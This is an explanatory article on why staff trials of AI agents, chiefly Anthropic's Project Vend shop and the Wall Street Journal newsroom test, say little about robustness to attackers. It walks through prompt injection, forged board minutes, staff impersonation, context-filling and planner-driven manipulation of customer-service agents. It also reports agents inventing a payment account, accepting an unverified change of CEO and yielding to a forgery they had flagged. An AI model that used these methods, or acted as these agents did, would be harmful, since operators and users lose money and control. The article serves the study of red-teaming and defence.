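# Capability and Robustness in AI Agents: What Internal Trials Reveal About Adversarial Deployment

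## What an agent trial is, and how capability differs from robustness

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) to which a developer has given tools, a goal and some freedom to act. A chatbot only writes replies, whereas an agent can place orders, send messages or change files. Before releasing an agent to the public, a developer often runs an internal trial, in which the company's staff use the agent while its makers watch and can step in. The trial leaves a record of jobs finished, money made or lost, and complaints. That record mostly reflects the agent's capability, which is how well it works for people who want it to work. Robustness is how well it would hold up against people who want to cheat it, and a good score on one property is weak evidence about the other.

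### What an agent consists of

A shop assistant of this kind is software that sets the prices and orders the stock for a small shop in an office. According to Mondaq's summary, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, lists a model, instructions, memory, planning and tools among the core components of an agent. In the shop, the model interprets each request and plans the next step. The operator's standing instructions tell it to keep the shelves full, make a profit and be polite. The tools let the model look up suppliers, change prices and submit orders. Memory holds past orders and notes about customers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) separates the memory of the current conversation from stores that persist between sessions. This difference matters in the shop because a falsehood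 that a customer gets into the long-term store can still affect prices a month later.

These parts work in a loop. For example, when a customer asks for a case of sparkling water, the software passes the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the relevant notes, and the model outputs a request to search supplier sites. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then outputs a price or another search request, and the loop continues until the job is done. Instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text, so the model can treat a sentence on a supplier's web page as a command. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses in such applications to this design.

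Permissions are software rules outside the model that limit what its tools will carry out, such as a price floor, a spending cap, or a required human signature on any order above $100. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, points out that an attack's success depends both on how the agent interprets what it reads and on the controls its environment enforces. A model that is harmless in one shop could therefore be ruinous in another, so a trial result applies only to the combination of model and permissions tested.

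Permissions are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Others include training the model to refuse certain requests, asking the user to confirm before an important action, and running a separate program that checks for suspicious text.

### Capability and robustness

Capability is how well the agent does its task when no one is trying to defeat it, either directly or through the data it encounters. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that competence holds "in specific conditions". In a staff trial, one of those conditions is that every customer is a colleague.

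Definitions of robustness vary more. The same glossary defines it broadly as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, which includes resisting deliberate attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also counts stability when users or data differ from what the developer prepared for, and uses the term "adversarial robustness" only for inputs that an attacker has crafted. The adversarial sense is the one to use when judging a trial. In this sense, robustness is how far the agent avoids forbidden outcomes when someone is trying to cause them. A forbidden outcome is a specific action or disclosure, such as selling below cost or releasing a customer's home address.

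Suppose the shop assistant serves 100 customers in a month. Ninety-nine are honest and buy snacks at the listed price, bringing in $2 of profit each, or $198 in all. If the trial ended there, it would have recorded no failures. The hundredth customer spends an afternoon trying one story after another until the agent accepts a claim to a special rate, then buys the entire stock, which cost the shop $5,000, for a dollar. The agent served 99% of its customers well, but the shop has lost $4,801 overall. It would take the profit from about 2,500 honest customers to cover the loss on that one sale.

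An agent can be capable without being robust because honest users and adversaries choose their inputs differently. An adversary is a person or program that picks inputs to make the agent act against the interests of its operator or user. Honest customers send typical requests, and a capability score is in effect an average over those. If one message in a million would make the agent give away its stock, honest customers will almost never send it, and the average will not reflect it. An adversary searches for exactly that message and, after finding it, can send it again to the same shop or to any other shop that runs the same agent.

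Training is part of the reason such messages exist. NIST describes inputs that a model's general training covers but its safety training does not, so the model understands the request but does not refuse it. It also describes attacks that set a model's tendency to follow the user's instructions against its safety rules. Following instructions is much of what makes a good shop assistant. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a small shop for the company's staff. Good-faith business improved a great deal, but adversarial colleagues kept fooling the agent.

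The best public evidence on what search and repetition achieve comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on an open contest held in March and April 2025, with AI developers among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They got feedback in real time, could revise and retry their attacks, and earned prize money for successes. Only about one in thirty attempts worked (a little over 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million), but every model repeatedly committed every type of violation the organisers had targeted. Those models are now old. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a later contest with 13 models and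 more than 250,000 attempts. Models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once against each of them.

### Three sources of trouble

When an agent does something it should not, the cause may be its own error, its user, or a third party. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that uses a web browser, similarly divides the risks into model mistakes, harmful tasks and prompt injections.

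An agent can make mistakes without an adversary. For example, the shop assistant might misread a pack size and order forty cases when it needed forty cans. Such errors occur at some rate with ordinary users, so a long trial with honest staff will reveal the common ones, though perhaps not the rare and expensive ones. Robustness against attackers does not prevent these errors, since an agent that resists all manipulation may still order the wrong product. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* accordingly treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

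The hundredth customer is an example of manipulation by the user. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. Many definitions were written for chatbots and refer to harmful text, such as instructions for building a weapon, but someone attacking an agent often wants it to take an action. The attacker doesn't need technical skill. A plausible lie about a promised discount is enough if it leads the agent to make a sale its rules forbid. NIST uses the term "direct prompt injection" for cases where users try to override the application designer's instructions by supplying their own, which the system appends to the designer's more trusted ones.

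In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who "never interacts with the model directly" (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026). The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent fetches while doing its legitimate work. For example, a supplier might plant text in a product listing that leads the shop assistant to order from that supplier at any price. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. In a test by Anthropic, a malicious email posing as a security notice led a browser agent to delete the user's messages without asking for confirmation.

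The attack routes a trial covers strongly affect what it can find. In the 2025 contest, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that traditional adversarial testing assumes a malicious human user, and so misses hostile environments and other AI agents. A staff trial has the same gap if colleagues only chat with the shopkeeper, because even those who try to trick it leave the supplier's web page untested.

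### The stages before and after release

Developers usually release an agent to more users in stages. The order varies, and some stages overlap or are skipped, but as the number of users grows, the developer knows less about them and has fewer chances to catch a bad action before it takes effect.

| Stage | Who the users are | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated benchmark | Scripted or simulated customers | The researchers, who can stop and rerun the test at no cost |
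| Internal trial | The developer's own staff | The makers, who watch the agent and can halt or undo its actions |
| Invited outside testers | Hired red-teamers, contest entrants, partner organisations | The developer or the host of the test, often with nothing real at stake |
| Limited preview | Selected customers with real accounts | The user, by refusing to confirm an action; the developer, by narrowing or withdrawing access |
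| General release | Anyone, adversaries included | The user and automated safeguards at the time; the developer mostly afterwards |

Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Internal use can expose some of what benchmarks miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, then built new tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited use.

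Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* documents well the step from staff to selected customers for a browser extension that lets the company's model Claude click buttons and fill in forms. Inside the company, early versions had brought appreciable improvements in managing calendars, drafting emails and handling expense reports. These results show capability, but they would not have indicated how often attacks on the agent succeed. Anthropic tested that with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all of them indirect injections. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded; with them, 11.2% did. These are the developer's own figures, and they come from a mode in which the agent acts mostly without asking the user to confirm.

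Anthropic then opened the extension to 1,000 paying subscribers and held back wider release while it worked to bring the rates much closer to zero. It asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical. It tested externally because internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. Anthropic had chosen the users but not the web pages they visited, so the preview could expose the agent to real planted instructions but provide little evidence about users who set out to manipulate it. At a later launch, Anthropic reported significant progress on robustness since the preview, again based on an internal test.

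Testing continues after general release. NIST recommends continuous evaluation because a test result describes an agent only at the time of the test, and attackers keep inventing new methods. After release, though, a failure affects a customer, and a developer who learns of it from the logs may be too late to undo it.

A profitable month selling to colleagues in the office shop shows that this model, with these instructions, tools and permissions, can run the shop for similar customers under supervision. It doesn't show how much a determined stranger could extract. The trial would show much more if outsiders were paid for every forbidden sale and could tamper with the supplier pages as well as talk to the agent. Even then, NIST cautions that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find.

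## Reading a trial: Project Vend with staff and with journalists

In Project Vend, the same shop agent served honest customers, mischievous colleagues and, later, outsiders who tried to break it. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents by having them run small businesses. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, took requests over Slack, chose the stock and set the prices. Two phases ran among Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic published a report on each. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes what happened when the agent moved to the newspaper's newsroom.

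| Set-up | Model | Customers | Who controlled purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff in San Francisco | Andon Labs staff, who played the wholesaler |
| Phase two, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Anthropic staff in San Francisco, New York and London | A human, whom the agent had to ask before buying |
| Newsroom, first version, from November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A handful of journalists, then nearly 70 | Stern, who approved purchases |
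| Newsroom, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a "CEO" agent | The same newsroom | The agent alone, for orders up to $80 |

### Phase one: losses in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic instructed the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products, and told it it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout, email Andon Labs for help with restocking, and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

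The shop ran for about a month and lost money. The agent's own mistakes caused some of the problems. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It kept charging $3 for a cola that staff could get for free from a nearby fridge. On the morning of April 1, it announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never worked out what had triggered this.

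Anthropic's staff tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, and Anthropic lists this resistance to jailbreaks among the agent's successes. It was much easier to persuade about money. Staff talked it into providing numerous discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods that ranged from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

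So the same log shows both that the agent resisted jailbreaks and that anyone could talk it into a discount. These findings are compatible because they concern different forbidden outcomes, and a claim about robustness means little unless it specifies which outcome it covers. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to grant ordinary requests, and also blamed thin instructions and poor business tools.

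The largest single loss is harder to classify, but it belongs with the agent's errors rather than with successful attacks. After one light-hearted request for a tungsten cube, ordering heavy metal objects became popular in the office. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. The customers were hardly typical, but nobody had to deceive the agent, and entirely honest customers who wanted the cubes could have exposed the same mistake.

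### Phase two: procedures, a CEO agent and a profit

For the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models and rewrote the agent's instructions. It also gave the agent a customer database, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. A separate agent took over custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. The shop agent now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a product request. Its prices rose and the delivery times it promised got longer, and Anthropic counts this required check among its most effective changes.

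Project Vend's finances improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's weekly chart, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. Some of the gain had nothing to do with AI. For example, certain tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

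Anthropic also gave the shop agent a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. As CEO, it set sales targets and decided whether to approve requests to treat customers leniently. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the revenue entirely. The CEO agent turned down only about one in nine requests for leniency, denying more than 100 and approving about eight times as many.

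Those figures are ratios without starting amounts, so readers cannot tell from them whether the shop became less generous overall. Suppose a shop grants 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10 in a month, at a total cost of $400. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop grants 20 discounts and 60 refunds, and the total cost rises to $640, even though the drop in discounts would look like a great success if reported alone. Anthropic thought the business may have made money in spite of its CEO. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which is a general weakness of having one agent supervise another built on the same model. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, though firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

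Phase two also had failures that had little effect on the shop's finances. A product engineer asked the shop agent for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now. The CEO agent responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides to settle any difference from the market price later. It cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop agent and the CEO agent supervising it both lacked the relevant legal knowledge. The request contained no lie for them to detect, whatever the engineer intended.

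The impostor CEO resulted from deception. While staff were voting on a name for the new CEO agent, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a colleague's suggestion, "Big Dawg". The shop agent accepted this without evidence. Someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after Mihir, the colleague who had suggested "Big Dawg". The agent confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir himself had been elected head of the business. The project's overseers had to restore the CEO they had planned. Anthropic reports no financial loss, but in a shop handling real money, an unverified change of control could be worse than any discount.

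Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar attacks across the seven machines the company had by then placed in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent firms. One customer got an agent to agree to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The software gave the agent only users' names, so it could hardly tell the impostor from the real employee. No order went out, because a human still had to make the final purchase. The MacBook attack would therefore count as a success in a test that measured forbidden decisions by the agent, even though no money was lost. Both measures are useful, because losses reflect how the whole system performed, while the agent's decisions show what would happen without the human.

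### The newsroom

By late 2025, the attacks inside Anthropic had slowed. Staff had spent months testing the agent, and the company thought the novelty might be wearing off, so it offered the machine to The Wall Street Journal. The newsroom ran it for three weeks, with a starting balance of $1,000. Customers paid on the honour system, and Stern stocked the shelves and logged what was on them.

At first only a few journalists were in the Slack channel, and the agent followed its rules strictly. It refused to order a PlayStation 5, cigarettes or underwear. Then the newspaper opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent to act as a Soviet vending machine. It then announced that everything would be free for two hours. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, followed with an invented company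 rule, and the agent set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

By then the agent had lost more than $1,000. The final loss was probably smaller, because the newsroom returned the PlayStation and the article's headline gives a loss of hundreds of dollars. Stern could refuse purchases in this version. A human check had stopped the MacBook sale but did not stop the PlayStation purchase, perhaps because the person checking was also writing a story about what the agent would do.

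After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs brought in the second version, with the newer model and the CEO agent. The CEO agent ended the free promotion, and for a while the shop agent again rejected price cuts and special requests. Then Long came back with forged documents. A corporate charter gave the business a mission of fun for the newsroom. Minutes of a board meeting named colleagues as directors, suspended the CEO agent's authority and halted all for-profit sales.

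The shop agent told its manager, the CEO agent, that the minutes looked fabricated and that someone was attempting fraud. The CEO agent told it to accept no instruction from them until one of several named people confirmed that the meeting had taken place. Both responses were correct. But after the two agents discussed it further, the CEO agent accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again. Stern doesn't mention anyone confirming the meeting.

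The agents had therefore spotted the forgery but failed to act on that knowledge. They would have received full marks on a test that scored only their first reply to the forged minutes. The demand for confirmation was also no real barrier, because the agent that imposed it could drop it and the software had no fixed limit to keep prices above zero.

### What the profit measured

The climb from losses in April to steady profit in October does not necessarily mean that the agent had become harder to fool. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better instructions, which curbed unwise discounts, and partly to staff, who "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals", largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

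A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. The shop's weekly profit is roughly

profit = earnings from ordinary sales − (attempts to cheat × share that succeed × average loss).

Suppose ordinary sales earn $60 a week, staff make 50 attempts to cheat, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs the shop $20. The shop loses $100 to cheating and ends the week $40 down. If staff get bored and make only 10 attempts, cheating costs $20 and the shop ends the week $40 up, but the agent is as easy to fool as before because one attempt in ten still works. If the bored staff try to rig an election instead of haggling, their successes may not appear in the accounts.

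The trial can't show that the newer models caused the profit either, because the model, tools, instructions, procedures and division of roles all changed, and shops opened in new cities. Anthropic says that no clean line separates the phases. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to run the old model alongside the new one, with the new tools and procedures and the same customers. The newsroom trial came a little closer to a fair comparison, since the same people dealt with both versions within three weeks. But the second version had a CEO agent and more freedom to spend, and Long had already had practice.

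The agent also had human help. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention by its team. It found that reminders about profitability from its employees or friendly customers helped keep the agents on track. In Anthropic's office, a colleague stopped the onion contract and the overseers reversed the election. Yet the Fortune article *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input". Anyone judging a trial should ask for a log of every human intervention, because a profit made with such help is partly the work of the people who intervened.

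Many of the customers were also trying to trick the agent for fun. Andon Labs reports that most deployments saw several such attempts every day. The company valued them as free safety testing but conceded that they might make the trials less realistic. The staff trial was therefore an imperfect test of capability, and it was not a hard test of robustness. The agent would probably have earned more in an office where everyone was honest, and the newsroom trial suggests that it would have kept much less in a hostile one.

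### A failure, or useful red-teaming

Stern called the newsroom experiment "a complete disaster". The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists it as an incident involving financial losses and names Andon Labs as the deployer and Anthropic as the developer. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told The Wall Street Journal that everything that broke was something to fix. He praised the journalists' skill as red-teamers and said earlier models would have done far worse.

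Graham also said that the model in the machine had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers its users. Separately, according to a footnote in Anthropic's phase two report, the company did not add sophisticated new guardrails or jailbreak classifiers (separate models that block inputs or outputs that look like forbidden use) in either phase. Project Vend doesn't show whether such a classifier would have caught forged board minutes, and finding out would require a direct test.

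Stern is clearly right that this agent was not fit to serve strangers, since both versions ended with every price at zero. Graham is also right that the exercise was worth running. It cost some snacks, a fish and a few hundred dollars, and Anthropic learned that its agents could correctly identify a fraud and then submit to it, which it might never have learned from months of good sales figures.

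His claim of progress is less well supported. The article gives a message count for Long's first campaign but not for her second, so readers can't tell whether the newer version took more effort to break. The point about guardrails is fair, but it also applies to the good results. If the newsroom's losses are weak evidence of how a product with full safeguards would perform, so are the profitable weeks in Anthropic's office, because the agent there had no added classifiers.

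In 2026 about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg reports that it refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff. It did worse when it received dozens of requests at once, losing track of several orders and recording items as bought when they were not. The rejected letter is encouraging, but one forgery is a much weaker test than a reporter who persists for hours, and the article doesn't name the model or its safeguards. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson also said that the machine at Anthropic did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", but he was describing how it ran a shop, not how it handled attacks. The company has since moved on to shops and cafés open to the public.

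### Did a full context window weaken the agent?

Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that the collapse may have happened because the context window filled with instructions, conversations and history, making it harder for the model to keep track of its goals, priorities and limits. This is plausible, but the newsroom trial could not confirm it because other possible causes built up over the same period. By the time the window was full, the journalists had made many more attempts and learned from the failed ones, and the record may have contained earlier concessions for the model to imitate.

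Andon Labs' founders had already found evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that agents fail because their memory fills up. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, with the agent's memory capped in most runs at the latest 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). If that were so, agents whose memory filled sooner should have stopped selling sooner. But across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate comparison with one small model, though, agents with larger memories did worse, so the amount of text in memory may still have played some part. The models are now old, and no simulated customer was trying to cheat them.

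Later experiments varied context length directly. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to agents' tasks and counted refusals of harmful requests. One model's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while another's fell steeply from about 80%. Because the direction of the effect differed between models, it could not have been predicted for an untested one.

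Whether a rule requires or forbids something may also affect how long an agent follows it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models both requirements and prohibitions. In the clearest case, a model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it kept meeting its requirements every time. Repeating the rules restored compliance. These were trivial formatting rules, and compliance fell less in several other models. But "never sell below cost" is also a prohibition, and a shop agent that still greets customers and logs orders correctly might already have stopped following it.

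A rival explanation is that the content of the history causes the problem. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) told agents in a simulated investment fund to pursue one goal, such as profit, then exposed them to news and emails that favoured another, such as lower emissions. All four models drifted to some degree, and stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that newer models held to the profit goal for all 30 steps. But many of them drifted when they took over a history in which a weaker model had already done so. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the newsroom's second version, did not.

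The makers could test their explanation with the logs they already have. They could prepare several versions of the newsroom record up to just before the forged minutes arrived. They would then run the same model from each version, with the same tools and permissions, send it the same forgery and follow-up messages, and count the runs in which prices go to zero.

| Version of the history | What it isolates | Result if a full window was the cause |
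|---|---|---|
| Short, without earlier concessions | The starting point for comparison | The forgery seldom works |
| Long, with harmless conversation as padding | Length alone | The forgery works much more often |
| Short, with earlier concessions in place of ordinary chat | Content alone | The forgery works no more often than at the start |
| Long, with the rules repeated just before the forgery | Whether a reminder helps | The forgery seldom works |

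The last row is better evidence about a remedy than about a cause, because a reminder might help whatever had gone wrong. Fifty runs of each version would usually be enough to tell a 20% failure rate from a 50% one, but far too few to tell 20% from 25%. Another set of runs should vary the number of follow-up messages while holding the total length fixed, since persistence may cause the effect that the makers attribute to length.

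Even if conversation length turns out to be the cause, the agent would be no safer with strangers. Customers decide how long they talk, so an attacker can fill the context window on purpose. Gamage describes an attacker who does this without sending any malicious instructions.

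## What a trial with staff can and cannot tell you

Some of what happened in Anthropic's office shop would happen again in a public one. An agent that quotes prices without looking up its costs will do so with any customer. The steady autumn profit is much less likely to recur, because it came partly from staff growing tired of haggling. Anyone judging a trial can sort its results in four steps.

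1. Write each result as a claim about one outcome, with a count. "The agent made a profit" is too vague. "In 3,000 conversations, no colleague got the agent to sell below cost" will do.
2. Decide whether the claim reports a failure or the absence of one. Assume that a failure will recur in public unless the developer has fixed the cause and repeated the attack to check.
3. For an absence, compare the trial with the planned release on the ten points in the table below, and mark each point that made the trial easier than public use.
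4. For each marked point, look for another test that removed the difference, for example by paying strangers to attack. If nobody has run one, the result holds only for people who behave like the staff.

A single successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, whoever found it. A trial without failures only puts a likely upper limit on how often similar requests will cause one. If each request has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of n requests in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. After 3,000 requests without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will cause one. This assumes that future customers will send the same mix of requests, but attackers look for requests outside that mix. A clean record is therefore evidence that the agent can resist attackers only to the extent that capable people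 tried to break it.

Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on its chatbot Tay, and prepared for many kinds of abuse, before releasing it on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, a group of users got Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

### Ten differences between staff and the public

In this table, "too good" means that the trial makes the agent look safer than it will be in public, and "too harsh" means the opposite.

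| Difference | In a staff trial | In public use | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Dozens to thousands | Possibly millions | Too good: rare attackers and rare requests may never appear |
| Skill | Whatever the staff happen to have | Includes practised fraudsters | Too good, unless expert attackers take part |
| Motive and reward | A joke or a free snack | Money, goods or private data | Usually too good, though playful staff may attack more often than ordinary customers |
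| Patience | Fades with the novelty | Attackers can return for weeks or automate their attempts | Too good, especially late in the trial |
| Anonymity | Real names on company accounts | False names and new accounts | Too good |
| Fear of consequences | A real fraud could cost someone their job | Small for a stranger who is hard to trace | Too good, unless staff have permission to attack |
| Knowledge of the system | Staff may know its rules and tools | Strangers have to find them out | Too harsh for attacks, but too good for mistakes if staff know how to phrase requests |
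| Ways in | Often chat only | Chat, web pages, email and documents | Too good |
| Overseers | The makers watch and step in | Few people watch, and mostly afterwards | Too good if the trial counts only completed actions |
| Safeguards | Perhaps switched off or unfinished | Usually switched on | Too harsh if the trial lacked them; too good if the release will lack them |

The number of users matters even if staff are no more honest than anyone else. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a serious attacker. A trial with 70 people, about the size of the newsroom's channel, would have less than a 1% chance of including one, while a product with a million users would have about 100. Differences in skill widen this gap, since a few skilled attackers account for most of the successes in attack contests.

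Motive, anonymity and fear of consequences tend to be linked. An employee who tricked the agent into a $1,000 refund would have to keep the money under their own name, with their employer reading the log, whereas a customer might just enjoy the refund. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 attack messages that such a customer might send, covering ten areas of customer service such as refunds and billing disputes. Few colleagues would send these messages in earnest. Airline support was the easiest area to exploit across the five models tested. The agents had no tools and Zhang scored only their first replies, so the results show what an agent might agree to, but a real system might still block the payment.

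A developer can remove some of these differences by giving staff permission to attack and a reward for succeeding. Permission may make them bolder than the public, who could face prosecution for the same attack. Making them patient is harder. The reporter who sent more than 140 messages to the newsroom's agent had a professional reason to keep going, which most staff lack once the attack stops being fun.

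A trial should log what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. A record of only completed actions leaves out the ones that overseers stopped, such as the MacBook sale, which makes the agent look safer.

Safeguards can greatly change a trial's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports attacks on an agent using a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts with safeguards off and in none with the strongest set on. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. A trial without safeguards could therefore make a well-protected product look much worse than it is. However, users can leave the strongest set off and get only part of the protection, and the published browser figures don't cover that case. Anthropic also ran the tests itself.

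### The same requests with and without a strategy

Comparing an office trial with public use changes all ten things at once. Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) came closer to changing only one in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They sent the same forbidden requests to the same customer-service agents from two kinds of simulated customer. The first kind simply made the request. The second was a system called CRAFT, in which several language models planned how to get around the company's policy. These models identified the rules that blocked the request, invented a false premise under which it would be allowed, and listed true facts to withhold. Another model then held the conversation, adjusting to the agent's replies.

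The requests came from tau-bench, a test of how well agents complete airline and retail tasks under a written policy. Tau-bench compares the agent's actions with a list of correct ones. This is a poor measure of security, because an agent that breaks down before cancelling a ticket fails the task even though a cheating customer gains nothing. Nakash and colleagues therefore built a version called tau-break, in which an attack succeeds only if the agent takes the specific forbidden action the customer wanted.

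To find those actions for the airline tasks, the researchers ran an agent that had no policy and did whatever customers asked. They listed the consequential actions it took that were not on tau-bench's list of correct actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. After checking each by hand, they kept 20 of the 50 tasks. Most of the retail requests broke no rule, so they added one: the agent had to verify a customer's secret token before changing an order. The verification tool always rejected the token, so any agent that changed the order broke the rule. This gave 30 retail tasks.

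Each request ran four times. On the airline tasks, the customer without a strategy succeeded against GPT-4o in 42.5% of conversations (34 of 80), and the planner succeeded in 70.0% (56 of 80). So an office trial could have exposed many of these weaknesses if someone had simply asked for something forbidden. The retail results, in which GPT-4o played the customer throughout, are more worrying for anyone relying on a clean record.

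| Retail agent | One try, no strategy | One try, planner | Within four tries, no strategy | Within four tries, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7% | 15.8% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.3 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 18.3% | 31.7% | 40.0% | 46.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 got through 120 conversations with the plain customer without a single violation. By the 3/n rule, that suggests a failure rate below 2.5%, but only with that customer. The planner then got a violation in one conversation in six, and at least once on a third of the requests.

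Having a strategy did not always help. On the airline tasks, DeepSeek-V3 gave way to the plain customer 52.5% of the time and to the planner 53.8%. There were only 20 airline requests, so each one accounts for five percentage points. The planner had the full policy from the start, which helped it, but it did not learn from one attempt to the next, which held it back. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so how much planning helps against a current agent is unknown, though it would be surprising if it had stopped helping.

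Nakash and colleagues also tried three simple defences that change only the text the agent reads. Across the five models on airline tasks, the planner's success rate on one try averaged about 68% with no defence. Telling the agent that the policy outranked the customer lowered the rate to 64%, repeating the whole policy before each reply lowered it to 57%, and repeating only the relevant passages lowered it to 51%. These reminders are worth having, but they help less against an attacker who can try again. After four tries, the planner succeeded on about 85% of requests with no defence and 76% with the relevant passages repeated. (The main text of the paper puts the latter figure above 80%, but its results for the individual models average 76%.)

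### Are insiders the harder test?

Developers sometimes reply, with some justification, that colleagues are a harder test than strangers because they know how the system works. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic points out that its test attackers optimise against the test scenarios themselves and get many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up, and each further attempt raises the risk of detection.

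The IBM study allows a rough check, because Nakash and colleagues removed parts of their attacker one at a time. Without its knowledge of the policy, the attacker's success rate against GPT-4o on airline tasks fell from 70.0% to 55.0%. Without the part that planned the false premise, the rate fell to 46.6%, even though the attacker still had guidance drawn from the policy. That is barely above the 42.5% for a customer who simply asked. The exact figures are unreliable with so few requests, but they suggest that knowing the rules is mainly useful to someone who is planning to get around them. Most colleagues in a trial know some of the rules but have no such plan.

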